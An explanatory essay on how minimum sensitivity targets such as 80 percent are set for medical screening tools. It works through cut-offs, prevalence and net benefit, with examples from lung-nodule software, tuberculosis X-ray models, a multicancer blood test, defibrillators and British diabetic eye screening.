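# Minimum sensitivity targets for automated screening tools, and the case for and against a fixed figure such as 80 percent

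## What a sensitivity target is and what it costs

Screening means testing people who have no diagnosis, and often no symptoms, to find those who probably have a disease and send them for a fuller examination. The tool may be a laboratory test, a questionnaire or a computer program that scores an image. Almost any tool misses some people who have the disease and flags some who do not. A minimum sensitivity target limits the misses by requiring a tool to flag at least a stated share of the people who have the disease, commonly 80 percent, before anyone may sell it or pay for it.

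The rule mostly burdens people without the disease. Adjusting a tool to catch more cases also makes it raise more false alarms, and each one means another visit, scan or biopsy for a healthy person. The number of false alarms for each extra case caught depends on the tool and on how rare the disease is, and simple counting is enough to work it out.

### The terms, counted in one small study

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical tests in the United States. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) includes a small example that illustrates most of the vocabulary needed here. In it, 220 people undergo both a new test and the reference standard, the method used to determine who truly has the condition. By that standard, 51 people have it and 169 do not. The new test flags 44 of the 51 and one of the 169.

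Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 44 of 51, or 86.3 percent. Machine-learning researchers call this recall. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test leaves unflagged, here 168 of 169, or 99.4 percent. Prevalence is the share of everyone tested who has the condition, here 51 of 220, or about 23 percent. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 44 of 45, or 98 percent. Someone who has just tested positive can use it to judge how likely they are to have the condition.

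A different sample of 51 patients would have given a somewhat different sensitivity. A confidence interval is the range of values consistent with the data, and for 44 out of 51 the usual 95 percent interval runs from 74.3 to 93.2 percent. The estimate is above a floor of 80 percent but the low end of the range is below it, which is why some rules apply the floor to the low end. More cases narrow the range. By the same method, the interval is about 71 to 87 percent for a study that finds 80 of 100 cases, and about 77 to 82 percent for one that finds 800 of 1,000.

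The reference standard deserves some suspicion. It may be a biopsy, a panel of experts or months of follow-up, and the FDA guidance requires only that it be the best method available. Researchers used to call it the gold standard, but according to *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, they adopted the plainer name because of doubts about the validity of these standards. Two examples in UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter by Thomas Newman and Michael Kohn, show how a study can inflate sensitivity. Studies of blood tests for acute pancreatitis often define the disease as any two of three features, one of which is a high result on those same blood tests. In the other example, doctors and nurses judged newborn jaundice by eye, and the sign they looked for had a sensitivity of 97 percent for a raised blood level of bilirubin, the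 yellow pigment. But the researchers enrolled only babies who were going to have a blood test anyway, so the study included few babies who looked hardly yellow, and few of the cases that a visual check would have missed. A sensitivity of 97 percent would meet almost any minimum target, so a target does not protect against this kind of study design.

### A rule and a setting

Most screening tools produce a score and flag anyone who scores above a chosen cut-off. The cut-off is a setting on the tool, whereas the sensitivity floor is a rule that people impose from outside. Lowering the cut-off flags more people, both with and without the disease, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (the share of people without the disease whom the tool flags) for every possible cut-off. Changing the cut-off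 only moves the tool to another point on the same curve, while a better tool has a higher curve.

If 1 percent of 10,000 people screened have a disease, 100 are ill and 9,900 are not. A tool with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent at a strict cut-off would find 80 cases and miss 20. It would also flag 495 healthy people, so about one in seven of the 575 people flagged would have the disease.

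Suppose the cut-off is lowered until sensitivity reaches 95 percent, and specificity drops to 80 percent. The tool now finds 95 cases and misses 5, but it also flags 1,980 healthy people, so only about one in 22 of the 2,075 people flagged has the disease. With the lower cut-off, the tool finds 15 more cases and raises 1,485 more false alarms, or 99 for each extra case. Whether 99 is too many depends on the exchange rate, meaning the number of false alarms that people would accept to find one more case.

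The figure of 99 comes from the rarity of the disease. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate both rose by 15 percentage points, but 15 percent of 100 people is 15 and 15 percent of 9,900 is 1,485. In general, with prevalence written as *p*:

extra false alarms per extra case = (rise in false-positive rate ÷ rise in sensitivity) × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

Positive predictive value depends on prevalence in a similar way:

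positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The same two cut-offs therefore give very different results in different populations.

| Prevalence | Positive predictive value at 80% sensitivity, 95% specificity | Positive predictive value at 95% sensitivity, 80% specificity | Extra false alarms per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 999 |
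| 1% | 13.9% | 4.6% | 99 |
| 10% | 64.0% | 34.5% | 9 |

The positive predictive value of even the very specific test in the FDA's example would fall from 98 percent to about 60 percent if only 1 percent of the people tested had the condition. Prevalence also determines how many missed cases a minimum sensitivity allows, as *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* illustrates with tuberculosis testing. Among 10,000 people, a test with a sensitivity of exactly 80 percent would miss two cases when prevalence is 0.1 percent and 200 when it is 10 percent.

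### The same trade in a lung-scan program

Tushar and Lo (2026), in *Tri-Reader*, published the counts behind their choice of a cut-off, which few developers do in such detail. Tri-Reader is free software that lists possible lung nodules (small growths, some of them cancers) on chest CT scans, as a starting point for a human annotator. Two detectors search each scan, and any spot that both mark goes on the list. Where they disagree, two further models each estimate the chance of cancer, and the program adds the spot if the average reaches the cut-off. A spot below the cut-off can still be listed if its detection score is high enough. To choose the cut-off, Tushar and Lo tried a range of values on about 1,560 validation candidates, 417 of them cancers.

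| Cut-off | Cancers missed, of 417 | Recall | False alarms | Candidates passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20 | 0.95 | 725 | 71.8% |
| 0.08 | 10 | 0.98 | 866 | 81.5% |
| 0.04 | 5 | 0.99 | 1,048 | 93.5% |
| 0.02 | 0 | 1.00 | 1,117 | 98.2% |

They chose a threshold of 0.10. At that setting the step keeps 397 cancers, a recall of 0.95, and passes on about 72 percent of the candidates it receives. Lowering the threshold to 0.08 would recover ten more cancers, with about 14 more false alarms for each. Recovering the last ten would add about 25 false alarms for each, and the step would then pass on nearly every candidate.

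These numbers make the trade-off look better than it would if cancers were rarer, because more than a quarter of the validation candidates were cancers. If the same cut-off performed equally well on 10,000 candidates of which 1 percent were cancers, it would pass on about 95 cancers along with some 6,300 other spots. A recall of 0.95 at one step, on the data used to choose the setting, also does not show that the whole program would find 95 percent of cancers. On a separate test set of 198 scans, Tri-Reader found 30 of 33 confirmed cancers, or 91 percent, but 33 cancers are too few to tell whether the true figure is nearer 80 or 95. Tri-Reader produced 13.0 candidates per scan, compared with 23.1 from the detector that Tushar and Lo used for comparison.

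### Why a floor on sensitivity alone is empty

Any scoring tool will flag everybody if its cut-off is low enough. The UCSF chapter notes that "any test can be 100% sensitive if specificity can be zero". Even a program that flagged 80 percent of the 10,000 people at random would find, on average, 80 of the 100 cases and so meet an 80 percent floor. It would also flag 7,920 healthy people, and a flagged person would be no more likely to have the disease than anyone else. More generally, the FDA guidance states that a test has no diagnostic value when its sensitivity equals one minus its specificity, which is why the agency wants the two figures presented together.

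*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad, 2026) reports a real case close to the lottery. It tested four image models as tuberculosis screeners on chest X-rays. Three had medical training data, while the comparator, OpenCLIP, had learned from general images and captions. For each model, the researchers took the highest cut-off that still caught 95 percent of the tuberculosis cases in one large collection, then applied it unchanged to four other sets of images. Sensitivity stayed at 95 percent or more in only four of the sixteen trials, and two of those were OpenCLIP's. On X-rays from Shenzhen, OpenCLIP reached 97.6 percent sensitivity but cleared only 14 of 326 normal images. On another set it reached 96.0 percent and cleared about 40 of 1,600 images without tuberculosis. Yet it was the weakest of the four models at telling the two groups apart. In the Shenzhen images, it ranked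 a tuberculosis X-ray above a normal one 62 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Judged only on how often it met the 95 percent floor, OpenCLIP would have tied with the best of the medical models and beaten the other two.

A single model can also miss positives at one cut-off and raise false alarms at another. In *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026), one version of a program for reading single CT slices gave such low scores that it flagged none of 242 positive slices at the ordinary cut-off of 0.5. With a cut-off that kept at least 90 percent sensitivity on validation data, it flagged all 242 but cleared only three to six of 567 negative slices.

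So a sensitivity floor has to be paired with either a minimum specificity or a limit on workload, the number of flagged people whom someone must then examine. Net benefit combines both sides in one figure by subtracting weighted false alarms from the cases found. Software for public defibrillators, which must recognise the heart rhythms that call for a shock, has to meet requirements for both sensitivity and specificity under the American Heart Association's criteria. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (2026) searched a grid of cut-offs, kept those that met the sensitivity floor, and chose the one with the highest specificity. Specificity was the harder requirement to meet, and the chosen cut-off was 0.70, well above the default of 0.5. With only the sensitivity floor to meet, there would have been no reason to give up any sensitivity.

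### A cut-off that meets the floor in one place may miss it in another

Tuning a cut-off to meet a floor shows only that it meets the floor for the patients in the tuning data. For programs that read images, sensitivity and specificity are less stable than *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* suggests. It describes them as generally considered stable for a given test, unlike predictive values, which change with prevalence. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two X-ray classifiers on images from one American hospital and ran them at Stanford and in Hanoi. The programs still ranked sick above healthy nearly as well at Stanford, and better in Hanoi, but the cut-offs did much worse. At Stanford, one program's sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4 percent to 0.8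 percent, or one image out of 121. The other program's sensitivity for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) rose from 49.5 to 70.0 percent, so shifting every cut-off in the same direction would not have corrected both changes.

Specificity depends just as much on which patients are screened. In the tuberculosis audit by Akhtar and colleagues, CheXficient, a model trained on chest X-rays, kept a sensitivity of 97.6 percent on a Vietnamese collection and cleared 35 percent of the images without tuberculosis. But it cleared only one of the 210 images from patients with pneumonia and none of the 73 from patients with lung tumours. A clinic that sees many patients with other lung diseases would get far more false alarms at that cut-off than the overall figure suggests, so both sensitivity and specificity need checking on local patients.

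Regulators set minimum sensitivity targets as a condition of sale, and public and private payers set them as a condition of coverage. Health programmes include them in the standards for their own screening services and in specifications for tests they want developed. Organisers of algorithm competitions use them in scoring.

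## Working out a minimum sensitivity from the consequences of errors

A regulator or health programme can choose a round number as its minimum sensitivity, or it can derive the figure from the consequences for people the tool misclassifies. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) gives steps for the second approach, written for researchers planning a study of a test's accuracy. The steps produce the lowest sensitivity and the lowest specificity that would justify the test's intended use.

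Researchers seldom work out a minimum sensitivity from the consequences of errors. Korevaar and colleagues cite a review of 126 published accuracy studies, of which only 12 percent reported a statistical test of any hypothesis related to their aims. Most drug trials, by contrast, begin with a stated hypothesis. Without one, investigators can declare a test useful whatever sensitivity and specificity they find.

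### The steps, applied to sore throats

The worked example comes from an earlier study by Jérémie Cohen, one of Korevaar's co-authors, and other colleagues of children aged 3 to 14 with sore throats. About a third of such children have group A streptococcus, a bacterial infection for which guidelines recommend antibiotics. The rest have viruses, which antibiotics do not help. Cohen's team wanted to know whether simple rules based on signs and symptoms could tell the two apart.

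The first step is to describe the clinical pathway (the condition, the patients, the setting and the other tests available), because the same test can perform differently in different settings. The children in the example saw paediatricians in private offices. A rapid test there would catch about 86 percent of the infections, and a throat culture, the reference standard, could take 48 hours. Doctors often prescribed antibiotics without any test.

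The second step is to define the new test's role. It may be used before an existing test to decide who needs that test (triage), follow an existing test to make the result more accurate, replace one, or create a new testing pathway, as a new screening programme does. A triage test meant to rule out disease needs high sensitivity but can have low specificity. Korevaar and colleagues give the example of a test with 99.9 percent sensitivity and 30 percent specificity, which would spare 30 percent of the people without the disease any further testing and miss one case in a thousand. A test used later, just before a drastic treatment, generally needs a higher specificity. The sore-throat rules were meant for triage, to identify children whose risk was so low or so high that they did not need a laboratory test.

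Next comes the expected prevalence, which determines how many errors of each kind to expect. Cohen's team took it to be 35 percent.

The fourth step is to list the consequences of each error. A child whom the rule wrongly cleared would go untreated and be ill for longer, and might infect others or develop complications such as rheumatic fever. A child whom it wrongly flagged would take unnecessary antibiotics, which cost money, contribute to antibiotic resistance and can have side effects.

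The next step is to decide how many of each of these errors would be acceptable among 100 patients. Cohen's team chose a sensitivity of 85 percent because clinical experts wanted a strategy to find at least 80 to 90 percent of infections. They based specificity on a limit on prescriptions. Doctors were giving antibiotics to at least 60 of every 100 children, and the team wanted no more than 40. If 35 of the 100 children are infected, a sensitivity of 85 percent means about 30 prescriptions go to infected children. That leaves 10 for the 65 who are not infected, so the rule must correctly identify 55 of those 65 as uninfected, a specificity of about 85 percent.

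The last step is to turn the two minimums into a hypothesis that a study can reject. The minimums also determine how many patients the study needs. Cohen's team required the whole confidence region, not just the estimates, to lie above 85 percent on both measures. Five of the six rules they tested fell short on one measure or the other. The sixth had estimates above 85 percent on both, but its confidence intervals extended below 85 percent, so none qualified. Korevaar and colleagues caution that such a result does not make a test useless, because the study may have been too small or the criteria too strict.

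The consequences of errors determine only part of this answer. The limit on prescriptions sets the specificity at 85 percent once the sensitivity is fixed, but the sensitivity is the middle of a range that experts gave. Under the same limit, a sensitivity of 80 percent would have required a specificity of about 82 percent, and a sensitivity of 90 percent would have required about 87 percent. In a survey that Korevaar and colleagues mention, 67 of 84 paediatricians were willing to miss no more than 5 percent of these infections, which amounts to a minimum sensitivity of 95 percent.

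### One formula for both errors

Decision analysts combine the two judgements into one, the risk at which referring a person for further examination becomes worthwhile. It is usually written *t*. Suppose a doctor considers referral only just worthwhile for people with a 2 percent chance of disease. Of 50 such people one has the disease and 49 do not, so the doctor in effect accepts 49 false alarms to find one case. In general the exchange rate is (1 − *t*) ÷ *t* false alarms per case. With Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and *p* for prevalence, the net benefit of a tool is:

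net benefit = Se × *p* − (1 − Sp) × (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

The first term is the number of cases the tool finds, divided by the number of people screened. The second is the number of false alarms, divided by the same total and multiplied by the exchange rate. At a *t* of 2 percent, each false alarm counts as a forty-ninth of a case. A net benefit of 0.007 means that screening 10,000 people is worth as much as finding 70 cases with no false alarms.

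A tool also has to have a higher net benefit than referring nobody or referring everybody. Referring nobody has a net benefit of zero. Referring everybody finds every case but raises a false alarm for every healthy person, so its net benefit is above zero only where prevalence is higher than *t*. The table gives net benefit per 10,000 people, at a *t* of 2 percent, for the tool in the earlier example with a strict cut-off (80 percent sensitivity, 95 percent specificity) and a loose one (95 percent sensitivity, 80 percent specificity).

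| Prevalence | Refer nobody | Strict cut-off | Loose cut-off | Refer everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | −2 | −31 | −194 |
| 1% | 0 | 70 | 55 | −102 |
| 10% | 0 | 791 | 913 | 816 |

The best policy is not to use the tool when prevalence is 0.1 percent, to use the strict cut-off at 1 percent, and to use the loose cut-off at 10 percent. The strict cut-off meets an 80 percent sensitivity minimum at every prevalence, yet at 10 percent prevalence it does worse than sending everyone for examination.

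The formula also gives the value of one point of sensitivity in points of specificity, which is the exchange rate multiplied by *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). At an exchange rate of 49 false alarms per case, ten points of sensitivity are worth about 5 points of specificity when prevalence is 1 percent and about 54 points when it is 10 percent.

A single floor for every setting will therefore be too high in some and too low in others. At 1 percent prevalence, a tool with a sensitivity of 75 percent and a specificity of 99 percent has a net benefit of 73 cases per 10,000, slightly more than the strict cut-off in the table, but an 80 percent floor would exclude it. At 10 percent prevalence, even a tool that never raised a false alarm would need a sensitivity above 81.6 percent to beat referring everybody, so the same floor would admit tools that do worse than referring everybody. This second comparison assumes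 that the service could examine everybody. Where it could not, the tool only has to beat whatever the service does now.

### Where the threshold comes from

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, derive a risk threshold from the harms of the possible outcomes, using the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They rate the harm of a missed cancer at 95, their estimate of the percentage of such patients who would die or suffer severe illness. They rate a cancer that doctors find and treat at 15, and an unnecessary operation at 5. Finding and treating a cancer therefore avoids 80 points of harm, sixteen times the harm of an unnecessary operation, and the threshold is 5 ÷ (5 + 80), about 6 percent.

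With the cut-off at 6 percent, ADNEX had a sensitivity of 98 percent and a specificity of 61 percent. Researchers often prefer the cut-off that produces the fewest errors. Here that cut-off was 31 percent, which gave a sensitivity of 88 percent and a specificity of 85 percent. This rule implicitly treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad. Wynants and colleagues also tabulate a cut-off of 41 percent, the share of cancers in the data, where sensitivity was 83 percent and specificity 88 percent. An 80 percent minimum sensitivity would permit that cut-off. Under their own weighting of the two errors, however, its net benefit is about 34 cancers per 100 women, less than the 37 from operating on every woman.

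Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2016), in *Early-Phase Studies of Biomarkers*, applied the same reasoning to biomarkers, measurable signs of disease such as a protein in the blood, at a stage when researchers have to decide what accuracy to aim for. Their calculation requires the prevalence and the ratio of benefit to cost. Where nobody has stated that ratio, they look for a comparable situation in which doctors already act, and take the risk at which they do so. For a marker to beat a policy of referring nobody, it has to satisfy:

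Se ÷ (1 − Sp) > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

The biostatistician Kerr (2021) calculates performance targets for the three applications that Pepe and colleagues chose, in the teaching slides *Target Performance for Early Phase Biomarker Research*. The first is a marker for deciding which patients should have chemotherapy after surgery for stage 1 colon cancer. About 10 percent of these patients have a recurrence within a year. Doctors do not normally offer them chemotherapy, but routinely offer it to stage 3 patients, whose risk without it is 30 percent. The risk threshold for offering chemotherapy can therefore be no higher than 30 percent. For the marker to be useful at that threshold, its sensitivity must be at least 3.85 times its false-positive rate. Sensitivity cannot exceed 100 percent, so a marker that flags more than 26 percent of the patients without a recurrence cannot meet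 this requirement.

The second application is extra mammograms for women whose last one was clear. About 0.15 percent of these women develop breast cancer before their next routine mammogram. If a panel accepts 500 extra mammograms, two each for 250 women, to catch one of these cancers, then a marker with a false-positive rate of 5 percent needs a sensitivity of only 13 percent.

Screening for ovarian cancer is much more demanding, because only 25 in 100,000 women aged 50 to 64 develop it in a year and a positive result could lead straight to surgery. If doctors will accept ten operations for each cancer found, sensitivity must be at least 444 times the false-positive rate. A marker that found 80 percent of the cancers would have to flag fewer than two in every thousand healthy women. An ultrasound scan before surgery would remove most of the false alarms, and Kerr calculates that the marker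 could then have a false-positive rate of up to 7.5 percent. This assumes that the errors of the marker and the scan are unrelated, which she calls a big assumption.

The same tolerance can produce a stricter target. *Autoantibodies, antigen-autoantibody complexes and antigens complement CA125*, a study of blood markers for ovarian cancer, also allows at most ten operations per cancer but aims for five to leave a margin. In its calculation, ultrasound removes 90 percent of the false positives, whereas in Kerr's example it removes more than 98 percent. The study therefore limits the blood test's false-positive rate to 2 percent, compared with Kerr's 7.5 percent.

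A minimum of 13 percent for a breast cancer marker seems very low, and Korevaar and colleagues object that the approach of Pepe's team accepts tests with sensitivities too low to be of clinical use. The formula leaves out the price and discomfort of the test itself. At a sensitivity of 13 percent, the programme would test about 5,100 women for each extra cancer it found, which might be tolerable for a cheap blood test but unreasonable for an expensive scan. Korevaar and colleagues suggest also limiting how many people must take the test to produce one positive result. This is a reasonable argument for setting some minimum sensitivity, although the figure would depend on the test's price and discomfort.

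### A cancer blood test that helps at 49 percent and fails at 71

*Clinical Utility of Multicancer Detection in Symptomatic Patients* (Cruz and Korthauer, 2025) applies net benefit to Galleri, a blood test that looks for traces of DNA from many kinds of cancer. A machine-learning classifier then decides whether a cancer signal is present. The company GRAIL developed the test mainly to screen people without symptoms. A British study called SYMPLIFY instead tried it on patients whose family doctors had referred them for suspected cancer, to see whether those with a negative result could avoid the investigation.

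Cruz and Korthauer used data from 5,461 of these patients, of whom 6.7 percent had cancer. Overall, the test had a sensitivity of 66.3 percent and a specificity of 98.4 percent. The SYMPLIFY investigators concluded that it needed further work before it could rule out cancer, except perhaps in patients with suspected cancer of the upper digestive tract, where sensitivity reached 80.4 percent.

To weigh missed cancers against unnecessary referrals, Cruz and Korthauer used the referral guideline of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which sets clinical guidance for England. Its criteria aim to identify patients with at least a 3 percent risk of cancer. A threshold of 3 percent makes one missed cancer as bad as about 32 unnecessary referrals. Because the present policy is to refer all these patients, they calculated the benefit of a policy as the number of unnecessary referrals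 avoided minus 32.3 for each missed cancer. This version of the formula ranks policies in the same order as the first.

The results differ sharply by referral route. The test was least sensitive, at 49.1 percent, for women with suspected gynaecological cancer, but it was still useful. Only 3.7 percent of these women had cancer. Among 100,000 of them, the test would miss about 1,900 cancers, which count as some 61,000 unnecessary referrals, but it would clear more than 92,000 women without cancer. The estimated net effect was about 33,000 referrals avoided, with a wide interval from about 8,000 to 54,000.

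On the lung route the sensitivity was 70.8 percent and the test had practically no chance of being useful. Nearly 30 percent of those patients had cancer, so the test would miss about 8,700 cancers per 100,000 patients. At a referral threshold of 3 percent, those missed cancers count as much as 281,000 unnecessary referrals, four times the number of patients without cancer. The two routes also differed in the risk remaining after a negative result. For the gynaecological patients it fell from 3.7 to 1.9 percent, below the referral threshold. For the lung patients it fell from nearly 30 to 11.4 percent, so a doctor who refers at 3 percent would still refer them.

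Cruz and Korthauer then mapped every pair of sensitivity and specificity that would make a test useful at a given prevalence and threshold. On the lung route, even a test with perfect specificity would need a sensitivity above 92.8 percent, and any false alarms would raise that requirement. On the gynaecological route, a highly specific test could be useful with a sensitivity as low as 30 percent. An 80 percent minimum would therefore accept a test that harms patients on the lung route and reject one that helps patients on the gynaecological route. They propose choosing a separate cut-off for each route to maximise net benefit, which would not require retraining the classifier.

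Their favourable results need some caution. The calculation leaves out the price of the test, about 950 dollars, and the two-week wait for a result. It also assigns the average risk to every patient on a route, although a doctor may know that one woman's risk is well above 3.7 percent. Net benefit is an average, and Pepe and colleagues warn that their own version assumes some uniformity in the costs and benefits to the people tested. They want markers that meet a target to go on to studies of patient outcomes.

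### When a false alarm does the greater harm

In most screening, a false alarm leads to another examination and a missed case can lead to a death, so people accept many false alarms to avoid one missed case. A false alarm is more serious with a public defibrillator, because a positive result leads directly to a shock.

*Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR* (Lim, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Heart Association recommends a sensitivity above 90 percent for coarse ventricular fibrillation, the chaotic rhythm that most needs a shock, and above 75 percent for rapid ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm. The recommended specificity is above 99 percent for a normal rhythm and above 95 percent for other rhythms that a shock would not help, including the absence of electrical activity. The strictest figure applies to people with a normal rhythm,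 who have the most to lose from a shock.

*A review of progress and an advanced method for shock advice algorithms* explains this order. A wrong shock may itself cause a cardiac arrest, while a miss delays the right shock and so lowers the chance of survival. But a conventional device analyses the rhythm again every two minutes, so it has another chance to catch what it missed (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024, *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system*).

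Didon and colleagues studied a device that Paris first responders used on 285 patients, and its design shows the same priorities. It analyses the rhythm during chest compressions, which distort the signal, and if it detects a shockable rhythm, it has the rescuers stop for a five-second check before it advises a shock. The first analysis had a sensitivity of 92.9 percent for ventricular fibrillation but wrongly flagged 13.5 percent of the recordings with no heart activity. Adding the second check lowered sensitivity by 1.5 points, to 91.4 percent, and none of the recordings with no heart activity led to a shock. In *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of children in cardiac arrest, the defibrillator missed 9 of 85 shockable rhythms and wrongly advised a shock for 3 of 1,515 others.

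Specificity can also matter more than sensitivity when a false alarm puts nobody at risk. Programmes against intestinal worms survey a sample of people to decide how often to distribute drugs. Levecke, Coffeng and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of the required performance*, calculated how accurate the tests in these surveys need to be. If 2 percent of 1,000 people have worms, a test with 80 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity will return about 212 positive results, of which 196 will be false. Specificity therefore matters more than sensitivity as a programme nears elimination. The researchers also found that several combinations of the two allow a reliable decision. One is 76 percent sensitivity with 98 percent specificity, which an 80 percent minimum for sensitivity would exclude.

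### Disputed values, stated or unstated

All these calculations depend on an exchange rate, which critics can fairly call a value judgement on which people disagree. Kerr acknowledges in slides that the rate is difficult to specify. Wynants and colleagues add that reliable data on costs are rare and that doctors' judgements tend to differ from those of patients. Even an agreed threshold may change. In 2013 the American heart associations lowered the risk at which they recommended preventive treatment, and a later guideline from another American body raised it. Small changes can also affect the result. If the threshold for cancer referral were 2 percent instead of 3, which would be closer to patients' reported preferences, Galleri would have a high probability of being useful on only one of the three routes where it had one at 3 percent. A regulator might well prefer a fixed number that developers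 know in advance and nobody can reopen case by case.

But a fixed floor also implies an exchange rate between missed cases and false alarms, and the people who set the floor may never have examined that rate. For the tool with a strict and a loose cut-off, a floor of 95 percent would oblige every clinic to use the loose one, whether each extra case found brings 9 more false alarms, as at 10 percent prevalence, or 999, as at 0.1 percent. It is hard to think of a view about the harm of missed cases that would justify both rates. Adding a minimum specificity, as Medicare does for colorectal cancer tests, limits the number of false alarms, but the implied rate still varies with prevalence.

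Fixed targets do not usually come from a more open process either. *Target Product Profiles for medical tests* (Cocco, Ayaz-Shah and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 44 target product profiles, which are documents that tell developers what a new test must achieve. All 44 were for infectious diseases. The figures came mostly from consulting experts and reading the literature, and only nine profiles drew on mathematical models. Few specified what the test should do for patients' health, and none considered cost-effectiveness. Sixteen did not report how decisions were made, and patient advocates contributed to no more than three profiles at any stage.

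Wynants and colleagues suggest a way to evaluate a tool without agreeing on a single exchange rate between false alarms and detected cases. They would ask people for the largest and smallest number of false alarms they would accept per case, then report the tool's net benefit across that range. For ovarian surgery they propose thresholds from 1 to 50 percent. Disagreement about the exchange rate then matters only if the verdict changes within the range. On the lung cancer route, Galleri was useless at every threshold that Cruz and Korthauer examined, so people can reject it there without agreeing on a threshold. For suspected cancers of the upper digestive tract, it was useful at both 2 and 3 percent. For gynaecological and lower digestive cancers, the answer depends on how much people value an early diagnosis, so knowing that sensitivity is 49 percent, or 80 percent, is not enough to settle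 the question.

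## Diabetic eye screening: the 80 percent standard agreed in 1995

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensing layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, often causes no symptoms until sight has begun to fail, when treatment is less likely to restore it. The British health services therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes every year or two, and trained graders look for damage. England alone screened 2.14 million people in 2015–16 (Scanlon, 2017, *The English National Screening Programme for diabetic retinopathy 2003–2016*).

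In 1995 British clinicians agreed that a screening test for diabetic retinopathy should have a sensitivity of at least 80 percent and a specificity of at least 95 percent. These figures came from a meeting, and the surviving accounts of it do not explain the choice, whereas Cohen's team worked out their minimums for sore throats from stated consequences.

### The Exeter figures

The meeting was a symposium in Exeter under the auspices of the British Diabetic Association, a charity. Scanlon dates it to 1995, but Gibbins, Owens and colleagues (1998) date it to 1994 in *Practical application of the European Field Guide in screening for diabetic retinopathy*. Scanlon also prints the standard as "a minimum specificity of 80% and a specificity of 95%". The first figure should be a sensitivity, as Gibbins and colleagues have it. They add a third requirement, a technical failure rate of no more than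 5 percent.

Neither account gives a reason for choosing 80 percent. Gibbins and colleagues contrast it with earlier computer modelling of insulin-dependent diabetes, which had suggested that a sensitivity of 60 percent for any retinopathy would be the most cost-beneficial and that raising it to 80 percent would gain little. But the model assumed that doctors would review everyone with known retinopathy every six months, whereas the symposium was concerned with what screening should achieve in ordinary practice.

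Other writing from the period suggests what the clinicians may have had in mind. *Screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Jenkins and Mayon-White, 1996) gives one year as the standard interval between tests, so a person wrongly cleared would normally be tested again within twelve months. It also reports that using a camera and an ophthalmoscope (a handheld instrument for looking into the eye) together reached a sensitivity above 90 percent, but cost more than using either alone. Neither point is given as a reason for the 80 percent figure. NHS Scotland's training handbook *Diabetic Eye Screening Services in Scotland* (2003) does connect sensitivity with repeat testing, though only for the earliest signs of retinopathy. It warns that screening may often miss these, "and so regular checks are essential".

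The figure was also close to the best that examiners could do at the time. Gibbins and colleagues cite results in which Dutch general practitioners using ophthalmoscopes found 52 percent of cases and retinal specialists reading a pair of stereo photographs found 81 percent. A minimum of 80 percent would have favoured photography, but no record shows that the symposium chose it for that reason.

Gibbins and colleagues calculate that a test that just meets the two minimums has a positive predictive value of 55 percent, which is correct if about 7 percent of the people screened have the disease. In their own Welsh sample, 10 to 15 percent had sight-threatening retinopathy, so about 65 to 73 percent of the people such a test flagged would have had it.

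Most British screening groups adopted the figures soon after the symposium. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) later put them into its guidance. Primary Care Notebook's *Screening for diabetic retinopathy* summarises them as a sensitivity of at least 80 percent, a specificity of at least 95 percent and a technical failure rate of at most 5 percent. None of these versions specifies how severe the retinopathy must be, although a test's sensitivity depends heavily on severity.

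### People measured against the standard

Gibbins and colleagues tested general practitioners, optometrists and hospital diabetes specialists on patients from four Welsh practices. A specialist grading centre used photographic slides to decide which patients had sight-threatening retinopathy.

| Examiner | Ophthalmoscope: sensitivity | Ophthalmoscope: specificity | Slides: sensitivity | Slides: specificity |
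|---|---|---|---|---|
| General practitioners | 65.7% | 93.8% | 87.3% | 84.8% |
| Community optometrists | 82.2% | 89.7% | 91.1% | 82.7% |
| Specialist optometrist | 79.2% | 88.5% | 97.2% | 87.4% |
| Diabetes specialists | not tested | not tested | 88.7% | 91.5% |

Every group exceeded 80 percent sensitivity with slides, but none reached 95 percent specificity by either method. Gibbins and colleagues concluded that trained general practitioners and optometrists could provide an effective service, but warned that the community optometrists would refer too many people.

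The photography that England adopted only just met the minimum for sensitivity in one study. Scanlon reports a 2003 comparison of two digital photographs per eye, taken after drops had widened the pupils, with the seven stereo photographs that researchers use as a reference standard. Sensitivity was 80.2 percent, with a confidence interval from 75.2 to 85.2 that extends below the 80 percent minimum, and specificity was 96.2 percent. In a study of 1,549 people whose reference standard was an experienced ophthalmologist's examination, the same kind of photography had a sensitivity of 87.8 percent and a specificity of 86.1 percent. It would therefore meet the sensitivity standard in both studies but the specificity standard only in the first. The English programme tells patients in its leaflets that screening detects at best 90 percent of sight-threatening retinopathy.

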